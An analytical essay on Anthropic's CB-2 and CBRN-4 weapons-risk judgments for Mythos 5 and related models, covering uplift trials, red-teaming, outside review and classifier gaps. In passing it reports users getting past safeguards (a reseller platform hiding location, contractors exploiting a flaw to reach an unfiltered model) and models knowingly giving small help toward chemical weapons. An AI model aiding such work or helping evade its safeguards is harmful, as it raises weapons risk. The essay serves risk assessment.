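On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. For the CB-2 judgment, Anthropic tested the model without safeguards, using an earlier helpful-only version for the red-teaming and the weapons-related trials.

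Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, as it had many earlier models. It concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold but was "near the border". It also thought the model could probably speed up novel weapons development by well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success".

The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed CB-2 came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using language models, and the pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on the disease in question, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The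 graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

This is close to the CB-2 question of whether people without rare expertise can use a model to match those who have it. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if the two kinds of team were equally good. The result is weak evidence that generalists did better, though it suggests that the specialists had no large advantage. There was also no group without the model, so the 40 to 95 days are the graders' guess, and no team carried out its plan.

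Anthropic gave two other reasons to think the model might be at the threshold. In the protein test, Mythos 5 stayed accurate when given the misleading data, so it lacked the weakness that had counted against earlier models. Red-teamers called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said independently that it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

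On Dyno's design task, Mythos 5 exceeded the 75th-percentile benchmark, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. Its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile.

The evidence on chemical weapons was also stronger than in 2025, when Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own for Claude Opus 4. For Mythos 5, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three with only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better. Expert red-teamers in chemistry rated the model's help at or near specialist level, higher than the typical rating in biology. They also found arithmetic errors and invented quantities that the model presented as confidently as real ones. Some of its instructions for larger-scale work would need trained chemists to carry out, though a state program would have them.

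Against all this, Anthropic set two weaknesses that it considered most disqualifying:

- The model had few original ideas. It was good at recombining published knowledge, but reviewers rarely found its proposals new, and it tended to make designs more complicated than they needed to be. When it did go beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation.
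- It had poor strategic judgment. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it, made plans that were too optimistic, and sometimes carried on with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. It also missed how errors build up over a long program.

In a trial on catastrophic scenarios, five teams of three worked with the model. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps. All five chose the same general type of agent, and every plan had critical gaps.

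These weaknesses are more relevant to CB-2 than the errors Anthropic had relied on for earlier models. A program recruits a world-leading specialist largely for judgment about which idea is worth two years of work and when to abandon a plan. A model that agrees with its users and overlooks how errors accumulate is a poor replacement for that person, even if it can supply extensive knowledge.

Anthropic's broader reasons are less convincing. It noted that AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of a model takes scientific skill, experience with language models and repeated attempts. These points are reassuring about novices, but the team in the CB-2 definition has millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and could hire someone who knows how to use the model. Anthropic also expected that better prompting and software could fix some of the faults the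 red-teamers found, including invented citations.

It also admitted that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. This makes the verdict less certain, because graders may have overrated or underrated them.

### How a model can help significantly and stay below CB-2

Anthropic's two claims about Mythos 5 are consistent, because helping a team is different from replacing the person the team lacks. In an invented example, a well-funded team has a 5% chance of developing a novel weapon by itself and a 40% chance if it recruits a world-leading specialist. With the model but no specialist, its chance is 10%. The model doubles the team's chance, which is significant, but it is far from a substitute for the specialist.

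The definition also requires the model to help the team succeed from start to finish. Anthropic thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas". If a project has ten difficult steps and the model can replace the expert on three, the team still has to recruit someone for the other seven.

The verdict is therefore defensible as a reading of the May definition, but it is much less informative about danger. In the example, the risk from the team doubled while the model stayed below the threshold. Anthropic partly recognized this by assessing the risk separately from the threshold. It rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

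The verdict would have been much harder to defend under the February definition, which covered models that "significantly help threat actors". In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The main argument for keeping the model below the February threshold would have been that the weapons in question could not do damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic did not make that argument in its account of the judgment.

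CBRN-4 would have been even harder to rule out. Anthropic had placed the model near the border of a threshold that requires more capability, so it could hardly have shown that the same model was far enough below CBRN-4.

### Safeguards for Fable 5 and the risk of theft

Although Anthropic placed the model below CB-2, it added protections as if the threshold might soon matter. Fable 5 has classifiers that restrict frontier biology research as well as obvious weapons work. When they flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, the latest Claude Opus model answers it instead. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the full model.

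Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the safeguards were so broad because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. States were still a reason for the safeguards, although the definition of the threshold no longer mentioned them.

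Under its policy, Anthropic would respond in much the same way to a model that did cross CB-2, by extending protections like ASL-3 to more uses. The verdict therefore made little difference to what ordinary users could do with Fable 5. thezvi had also described this pattern. He expects labs to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it obviously poses the risk the threshold was meant to capture, even if it technically hasn't crossed it.

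The verdict matters more for security, because Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models past CB-2 at about SL4. Its Risk Reports are supposed to discuss whether Anthropic meets such recommendations. For Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security and acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. If it had declared that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, it would probably have had to say publicly that its security fell short of its own recommendation.

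This admission also removed the main argument for leaving states out of the ASL-3 security standard, which was that the models would not meaningfully help them. Anthropic now thought that Mythos 5 would materially help expert teams and that a state might be able to steal it.

Anthropic relied on two other reasons. It did not think that such states were prioritizing the attempt, or that they were more likely to obtain Mythos 5 than other models already on the market. The first reason is a judgment about the states' intentions, which could change without Anthropic noticing. The second leaves out what a state would gain from the theft. If a state is equally likely to steal two models, stealing the more capable one does more harm, and Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained.

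*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses the Mythos 5 case to argue for keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Anthropic reached different conclusions about the two kinds of weapon but added safeguards for both, which the essay takes as evidence that many real decisions fall between the two thresholds. The new levels would be based on which obstacles to building a weapon a model removes. This would suit a model that can replace experts on some steps. It would also make decisions like the one on Fable 5 easier to predict, because Anthropic would have to state in advance what triggers extra classifiers.

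### The August Risk Report

Anthropic had promised a fuller review of the threat from novel weapons in its next Risk Report. It published that report, which covers its models up to July 15, on August 14. According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low but emphasized substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic repeated its June position that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

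The report also revised a February verdict on known weapons, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic had rated that risk very low in February and now thought it had been low. It did not revise its February verdict on novel weapons.

The reason was that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even a CB-1 attacker.

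Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations whose content might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

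The gap probably did little harm, since most of the conversations were short and an inexperienced attacker would need help over a long period. But it weakens confidence in other statements about Anthropic's safeguards. The company had treated the classifiers as a main protection in its February report without considering these platforms. It also concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely.

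A second incident is more relevant to novel weapons because it involved Mythos Preview. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Nobody took the model's weights, and Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. A patient state program could have gained access by a similar route without stealing the weights.

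The report also covers an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to use it only internally. According to The Next Web, it had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers, but not by a state that steals the weights. If Mythos 5 was near the border of CB-2, a stronger model should be assessed at least as carefully.

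Nobody outside Anthropic has the final say on these judgments. Since April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, but it did not do so in August. thezvi thought it should at least request one next time.

### Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1

Two less capable models came out around the same time as these assessments. In June, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 could give attackers only limited help. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities and noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5.

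Opus 5 did not get the expanded biology safeguards, because Anthropic considered it a weaker model. The automated CB-2 tests don't support a large difference in ability. In September, Anthropic named Opus 5 as the previous best model on the sequence design task, and Opus 5 did slightly better than the newer Mythos 5.1 in the protein test with misleading data. Fable 5 sends blocked questions to the latest Opus model, which would have been Opus 5 after July. Some people whom the classifiers stopped were therefore getting answers from a model of similar ability, if the automated tests are a good guide. If those tests are unreliable, Anthropic's case depends even more on its tests with people.

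Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic found modest improvements over Mythos 5 and Opus 5 and again placed the model below CB-2. It gave the same two reasons as in June and added two weaknesses found in red-teaming. The model almost never invented citations any more, but it sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, which only someone who knows the field would catch. It also gave estimates without expressing uncertainty and made plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space.

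The experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 is like consulting a world-leading one. The median rating in biology was 2. Two of the chemists put the model at about the level of a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. No expert had yet given any Claude model a 4, which is useful evidence because a 4 is close to what CB-2 requires. But the chemists' ratings varied so widely that they suggest the result depends a lot on who does the testing.

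Anthropic also repeated the crop disease exercise, this time with two specialist and three generalist teams. The specialists scored slightly higher because they noticed small technical problems that the model had missed. But the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Together with the June result, these findings suggest that the model removes most of the specialists' advantage in this kind of planning.

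For the September judgment, the red-teamers used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, a weakness that the June judgment shared to a lesser degree. Anthropic suspected that this version's faults were somewhat worse than the released model's. It still considered the results relevant because it had seen similar faults in the final version, but the suspected differences "modestly reduce" its confidence. All four disqualifying weaknesses are faults of this kind. If they were worse in the tested version, the tests made the released model look safer than it is.

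Anthropic also reported less evidence from human tests than in June. It described red-teaming and the crop exercise but gave no uplift trial results, although its conclusion still referred to "uplift trials" in a sentence carried over almost unchanged from the Mythos 5 system card.

In November, Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the same reason, that people could misuse the models' advanced biology and cybersecurity abilities to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

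### The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 judgment

A group of outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

The reviewers mainly complained that the judgment depends on very few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have been involved, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also doubted that slow human tests could keep up as models improve faster, and wanted new automated tests aimed at the real obstacles to a weapon. Anthropic had used the same two automated CB-2 tests in September as in June.

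The reviewers also thought that Anthropic might be underestimating the model on the sequence design task. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. Anthropic's results give some support to this concern, since Mythos 5.1 scored higher on every measure when it had more time, twice as many tokens and reports on earlier attempts. The reports may explain much of that improvement, so Anthropic would have to vary only the time and tokens to find out whether the smaller budget had lowered the scores.

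The reviewers' most serious objection was the lack of independent checking. For the risk from automated AI research, Anthropic had given METR access to a version of the model before release, but it disclosed nothing comparable for chemical and biological weapons. An outside organization, Frontier Design Group, ran the crop exercise, but that one test did not amount to a review of the whole case. The reviewers wanted a third party to see the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion.

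Anthropic had already conceded part of this in the system card, where it disclosed its reduced confidence and promised to fix the problem with the helpful-only version in future tests. That fix would improve Anthropic's own evidence but still leave the public without an independent opinion. An independent opinion matters more for CB-2 than it did for the early CBRN-4 decisions because the verdict now depends on a few experts' impressions of a model's judgment.

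## How well do the tests represent a state weapons program?

Anthropic's tests for CBRN-4 fairly well represent the part of a state weapons program that a trained biologist could do at a desk over a few days. They leave out the laboratories, years of trial and error, large teams and secret results that a state can draw on. Some of these gaps probably made the tests overestimate how much Claude would help a state, and others probably made them underestimate it. Nobody has measured the gaps, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. Anthropic published very little evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons while CBRN-4 was in force.

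In its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic conceded that strong test scores are hard to translate into real help with a complex, months-long project. It was unsure how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on skill, and its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Anthropic was discussing known weapons and less sophisticated attackers, but these problems are at least as serious for states. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that key evidence about attackers and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, and that the law or other rules often prohibit testing.

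### Where the tests and a real program differ

| | State program | Published tests for CBRN-4 | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Many specialists who can check each other's work | Mostly individual experts | Could go either way |
| Time | Years | A few days | Could go either way |
| Alternative to Claude | Colleagues, internal records and past results | The internet | Overstates it |
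| Work | Laboratory work and production | Written plans and computer tasks | Overstates help toward a finished weapon |
| Feedback | Experiments that expose mistakes | None | Understates it |
| Subject | Weapons | Harmless or partial stand-ins | Unclear |

The comparison group is the clearest source of exaggeration. The expert trials compared people who had Claude with people who had only the internet. A state scientist without Claude can also ask colleagues and look up what earlier staff learned from failed attempts. In a hypothetical example, an expert scores 30% on a task with the internet and 60% with Claude, an uplift of 2x. Inside a program, the same expert might score 50% with help from colleagues and records, and 65% with Claude added, an uplift of only 1.3x.

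The short trials could overstate or understate how much a model would help a state program. A fast assistant is most valuable when time is short, and people in the control group might have found much of the same information if they had been given a month. But people also need time to learn what a model does well and where it goes wrong. A program that uses a model every day for a year would know this much better than someone who has had it for a few days.

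Team size has a similarly mixed effect. A team of specialists has fewer knowledge gaps for a model to fill, but is better at catching the model's mistakes.

Participants couldn't try out their protocols and go back to the model with the results, so the tests probably missed some of the help it could give.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a conventional weapons program that brought a test failure back to Claude. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, running several copies at once and giving each a role. They then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into service. Biological experiments are usually much slower than debugging software, so a biological program would get through fewer rounds of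 testing and revision, but none of the expert trials allowed any.

The effect of the harmless stand-ins is harder to judge. A model may do better on a harmless task because scientists publish more about it, so the test would overstate the danger. Or the stand-in may leave out the one difficult step where a state most needs help, so the test could miss the danger completely. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what holds state programs back.

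### What held past programs back

Zhang and colleagues call specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. One of their sources is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, compares several programs, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq. The book's main argument is that materials, money and written instructions were not enough. Programs also had to build up practical know-how and pass it from one group to another, and they were often bad at this.

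The Soviet program is the best evidence that resources alone aren't enough. It ran for decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Yet when it moved a production process to a new plant, getting it to work at scale took years, even with written procedures and experienced staff from the original site.

Secrecy made the organizational problem worse. Anthropic says that Biopreparat, the Soviet organization behind much of the work, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Scientists who don't know what a project is for, or who else is working on it, can't easily learn from people who have already solved the same problem.

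Iraq's program was much smaller. It grew quickly from the mid-1980s and had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads by the 1991 Gulf War, but the weapons were crude. Iraq had few experienced specialists, and its leaders wanted fast results.

A language model could plausibly ease some of these problems more than others. It can't make a frightened manager report a failure honestly, or stop a government from changing its priorities. It could keep records in order, explain one team's results to another and preserve some of what a departing scientist knew. Secrecy might also hinder the work less, because a program that keeps its units apart could give each one a broad source of expertise without telling it what the others are doing. No published CBRN-4 test measured that kind of help, so the tests may understate the uplift to a state program.

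A model looks less able to help with scale-up, which depends on equipment, materials and repeated attempts. It can only help people plan the attempts and interpret the failures. None of the published trials measured help with scale-up either. If production is holding a program back, better-written protocols would make little difference, and a high score for them would overstate the model's value.

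This history also suggests that the practical skills of a state program's staff, which novices lack, may not extend to work the staff haven't done before. The Soviet plant had trained people and still struggled, because much of the know-how was specific to a particular process. CBRN-4 is largely about programs attempting something they can't yet do well, so even an experienced team may lack the skill it needs.

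### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic gives two examples of tacit knowledge: recognizing the subtle visual signs that a reaction is ready for the next step, and knowing the unwritten parts of a protocol. A model that learned mainly from text may never have encountered this knowledge, and a scientist may not be able to carry out the model's advice without it.

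The Soviet experience and the large laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues both support the view that this barrier is high. In the trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. If the barrier is high, Anthropic's written trials substantially overstate how much closer a model would bring a program to a working weapon.

Some of the experts Anthropic surveyed thought the barrier might be lower than this. One reason to think so is that the Soviet and Iraqi programs predate many of today's standardized kits and commercial services, which can replace work that once took practice. Anthropic also points out that cheaper DNA synthesis and easily available equipment have lowered the material barriers.

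Models may also have picked up some knowledge that used to be tacit. Scientists describe failed experiments in papers and online discussions, and a model can combine thousands of such accounts. By 2025, models outscored specialists on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, they could also write better technical instructions than experts with PhDs and find information that experts struggled to find online, but the practical value of this for novices was uncertain.

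The wider research was also divided. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites one study that found no support in the literature for a significant increase in biological risk from public language models, and another that found recent models could give significant guidance. It adds that nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI was suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. If AI was not doing so, the main question for a state in 2025 was whether a model could improve steps that the state's scientists already understood.

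Both sides could be right about different steps. The tasks models are tested on are much more like diagnosing a failed experiment from a description than like handling a delicate sample. But the laboratory evidence comes from people with little experience. The most direct trial for CBRN-4 would give experienced scientists an unfamiliar but harmless laboratory task, with and without a model. Anthropic has not published such a trial. Until someone publishes one, the written trials are better evidence of help with planning a weapon than of help with building one.

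### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

CBRN-4 covered four kinds of weapon. A model that substantially helped a state with any one of them would plausibly have met the definition, so a full rule-out needed evidence on all four.

Anthropic prioritized biology and ran no chemical tests of its own for Claude Opus 4 or Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4, it drew on analysis by the UK and US government institutes. In the corresponding entry for Opus 4.5, it wrote only that it monitored for chemical risks, though elsewhere in the same document it described relying on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers can't tell whether any partner assessed Opus 4.5 for chemical risks or, if so, what the partner found.

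Monitoring doesn't fill the gap. It can catch someone misusing Anthropic's service, but it provides no evidence about what the model can do.

Anthropic put chemistry second because of the scale of the harm. In the February Risk Report, it argued that chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic levels, which would give people a chance to notice and respond. That is more reassuring about a terrorist group, which the police might stop after its first attack, than about a state, which can manufacture on a large scale and whose army can keep attacking after everyone has noticed. Iraq, for example, used chemical weapons repeatedly in its war with Iran in the 1980s.

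The wording of CBRN-4 is also a problem for this argument, because it includes no minimum number of deaths. The scale of harm is a good reason to test biology first, but it can't show that Claude would be of little use to a state's chemists.

The biology tests could stand in for chemistry tests if models were always at least as helpful in biology as in chemistry. Anthropic did not show this, and later evidence suggests otherwise. In June 2026, red-teamers tended to rate Claude Mythos 5's help more highly in chemistry than in biology. Mythos 5 is a much later model, so these ratings don't show that Opus 4 or 4.5 was dangerous, but they make it harder to assume that a model with weak results in biology would also be weak in chemistry.

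Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reports that, in some tests where the models operated a computer, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. This finding concerns the models' willingness to help and doesn't establish how useful the help would be. Usefulness is what matters for a CBRN-4 assessment, which already assumes that an attacker has removed the model's refusals.

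For nuclear and radiological weapons, Anthropic relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic and the NNSA have had a formal partnership since February 2024. The NNSA shares high-level results with Anthropic, which are unpublished, and the two use them to develop safeguards together.

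This arrangement is in one respect better than the one Anthropic had for biology. The NNSA knows which nuclear information is sensitive and has access to secrets that a private company doesn't, so it can judge whether an answer would help a weapons program. The secrecy is also easy to justify, because a detailed list of what a model got right could be useful to a state. But the system cards don't specify what result would count as a failure, or whether the agency assessed the specific question in CBRN-4. Anthropic could publish a one-sentence conclusion on that question without revealing much.

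When Anthropic later dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds, it argued that access to materials limits these programs more than knowledge does. This argument is more convincing for terrorists than for states. A state may already have a nuclear industry, and producing the material is partly an engineering problem that it can assign thousands of people to. Knowledge could therefore matter more to a state than to a group that has no realistic way of getting the material.

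The "CBRN" rule-outs for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 rested on published biology tests, nuclear and radiological results that Anthropic saw only in summary, and an unclear amount of outside analysis on chemistry. They are best read as findings about biological weapons, accompanied by Anthropic's assurance about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### What the 2023 baseline does

The RSP measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023. The system cards for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 repeat this baseline in their descriptions of the threat from novices but not in their CBRN-4 entries.

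Measuring uplift against a fixed year captures the combined effect of many small improvements. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of completing a project with the tools of 2023, and each of the next three models multiplies the team's chance by 1.25. The third model's uplift is only 1.25 compared with the second model, but almost 2 compared with 2023, because the team's chance has risen to 19.5%.

Anthropic gave its control groups the internet as it was at the time of the trial, which is a reasonable substitute for what was available in 2023. The internet had probably become somewhat more useful since then, which would make the measured uplift slightly too low. Leaving out the language models of 2023 probably made little difference. Anthropic cites an experiment from that year in which people planning a biological attack did not do significantly better with language models than with the internet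 alone.

The baseline fits states less well than novices. Public tools are most of what a novice has, but a state in 2023 also had its own scientists and secret data, and could use specialized biological design software. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats such software as a source of risk separate from language models. Anthropic often gave Claude specialist software in its automated tests, so a high score could partly reflect tools that a state's experts were already using.

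A comparison with 2023 also doesn't measure how much risk one company adds. In its Risk Report, Anthropic distinguishes "marginal" risk, which its own models add to the risk from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, which would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. If a state can get the same help from a competitor, Claude may provide a large uplift over 2023 but add little risk. The fixed baseline is nevertheless better for a capability threshold, because otherwise every company could point to the others' models and conclude that its own added nothing.

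### Scientists using Claude in 2026

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. It believed that no private company had published such evidence before. It did not name the countries or institutions, and none of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models.

- In May, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways related to how it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.
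- Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. It included the central hypothesis and the experimental design.
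- A researcher in a state-supported program used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and software for optimizing them. The stated goal was new medicines, but the same methods could produce harmful compounds.
- A researcher working for a national program used Claude to redesign toxins on a computer, and asked it to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports.

The first request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions. The platform hid their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions and used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same virus research.

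Anthropic could not determine whether any of this research served a weapons program. It did not claim that the scientists intended harm, since the same work can lead to vaccines and treatments. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation." The Soviet example shows that even an honest scientist may not know what the program is for. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

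The disclosure shows that CBRN-4 concerned a realistic kind of user. Scientists with links to states evaded Anthropic's restrictions to use Claude, and some got help without stealing the model's weights. In the two toxin cases, the classifiers mostly let the work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons.

These cases do not show how much Claude helped. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with what the same scientists would have done without Claude, and they might have done much the same work alone or with a competitor's model. Anthropic could read their messages but couldn't see whether their experiments succeeded. It also chose the most notable cases, so they aren't a representative sample of how state scientists use Claude. The grant application drafted in an hour might otherwise have taken the customer weeks, but saving that time wouldn't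 necessarily speed up the development of a weapon.

Anthropic estimated that the uplift to the researcher who used the weaker models was limited and mainly clerical. That may be right, but the help Anthropic described included coming up with studies and designing them, which is more than clerical work. Anthropic supported its estimate partly with what it already believed about those models' abilities, so the estimate isn't an independent check on the tests.

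Anthropic also wrote that tests of earlier models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had clearly shown them to be "well below the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" in dangerous biological research. It did not name Opus 4.5, whose rule-out it had found less clear. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) repeats the claim, along with Anthropic's admission that it can't give the same assurance about today's models. The claim is too strong for Opus 4. In Anthropic's expert trial, people with Opus 4 scored 82% higher on written protocols than people without it. The model may still have been of little practical use, since writing a protocol is not the same as doing dangerous research, but the tests did not clearly show that.

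The cases also can't show that more secretive programs aren't using AI. Anthropic finds users who leave enough clues in their messages. A state program that ran a stolen copy of Claude, or a freely downloadable model, on its own computers would leave Anthropic no messages to read.
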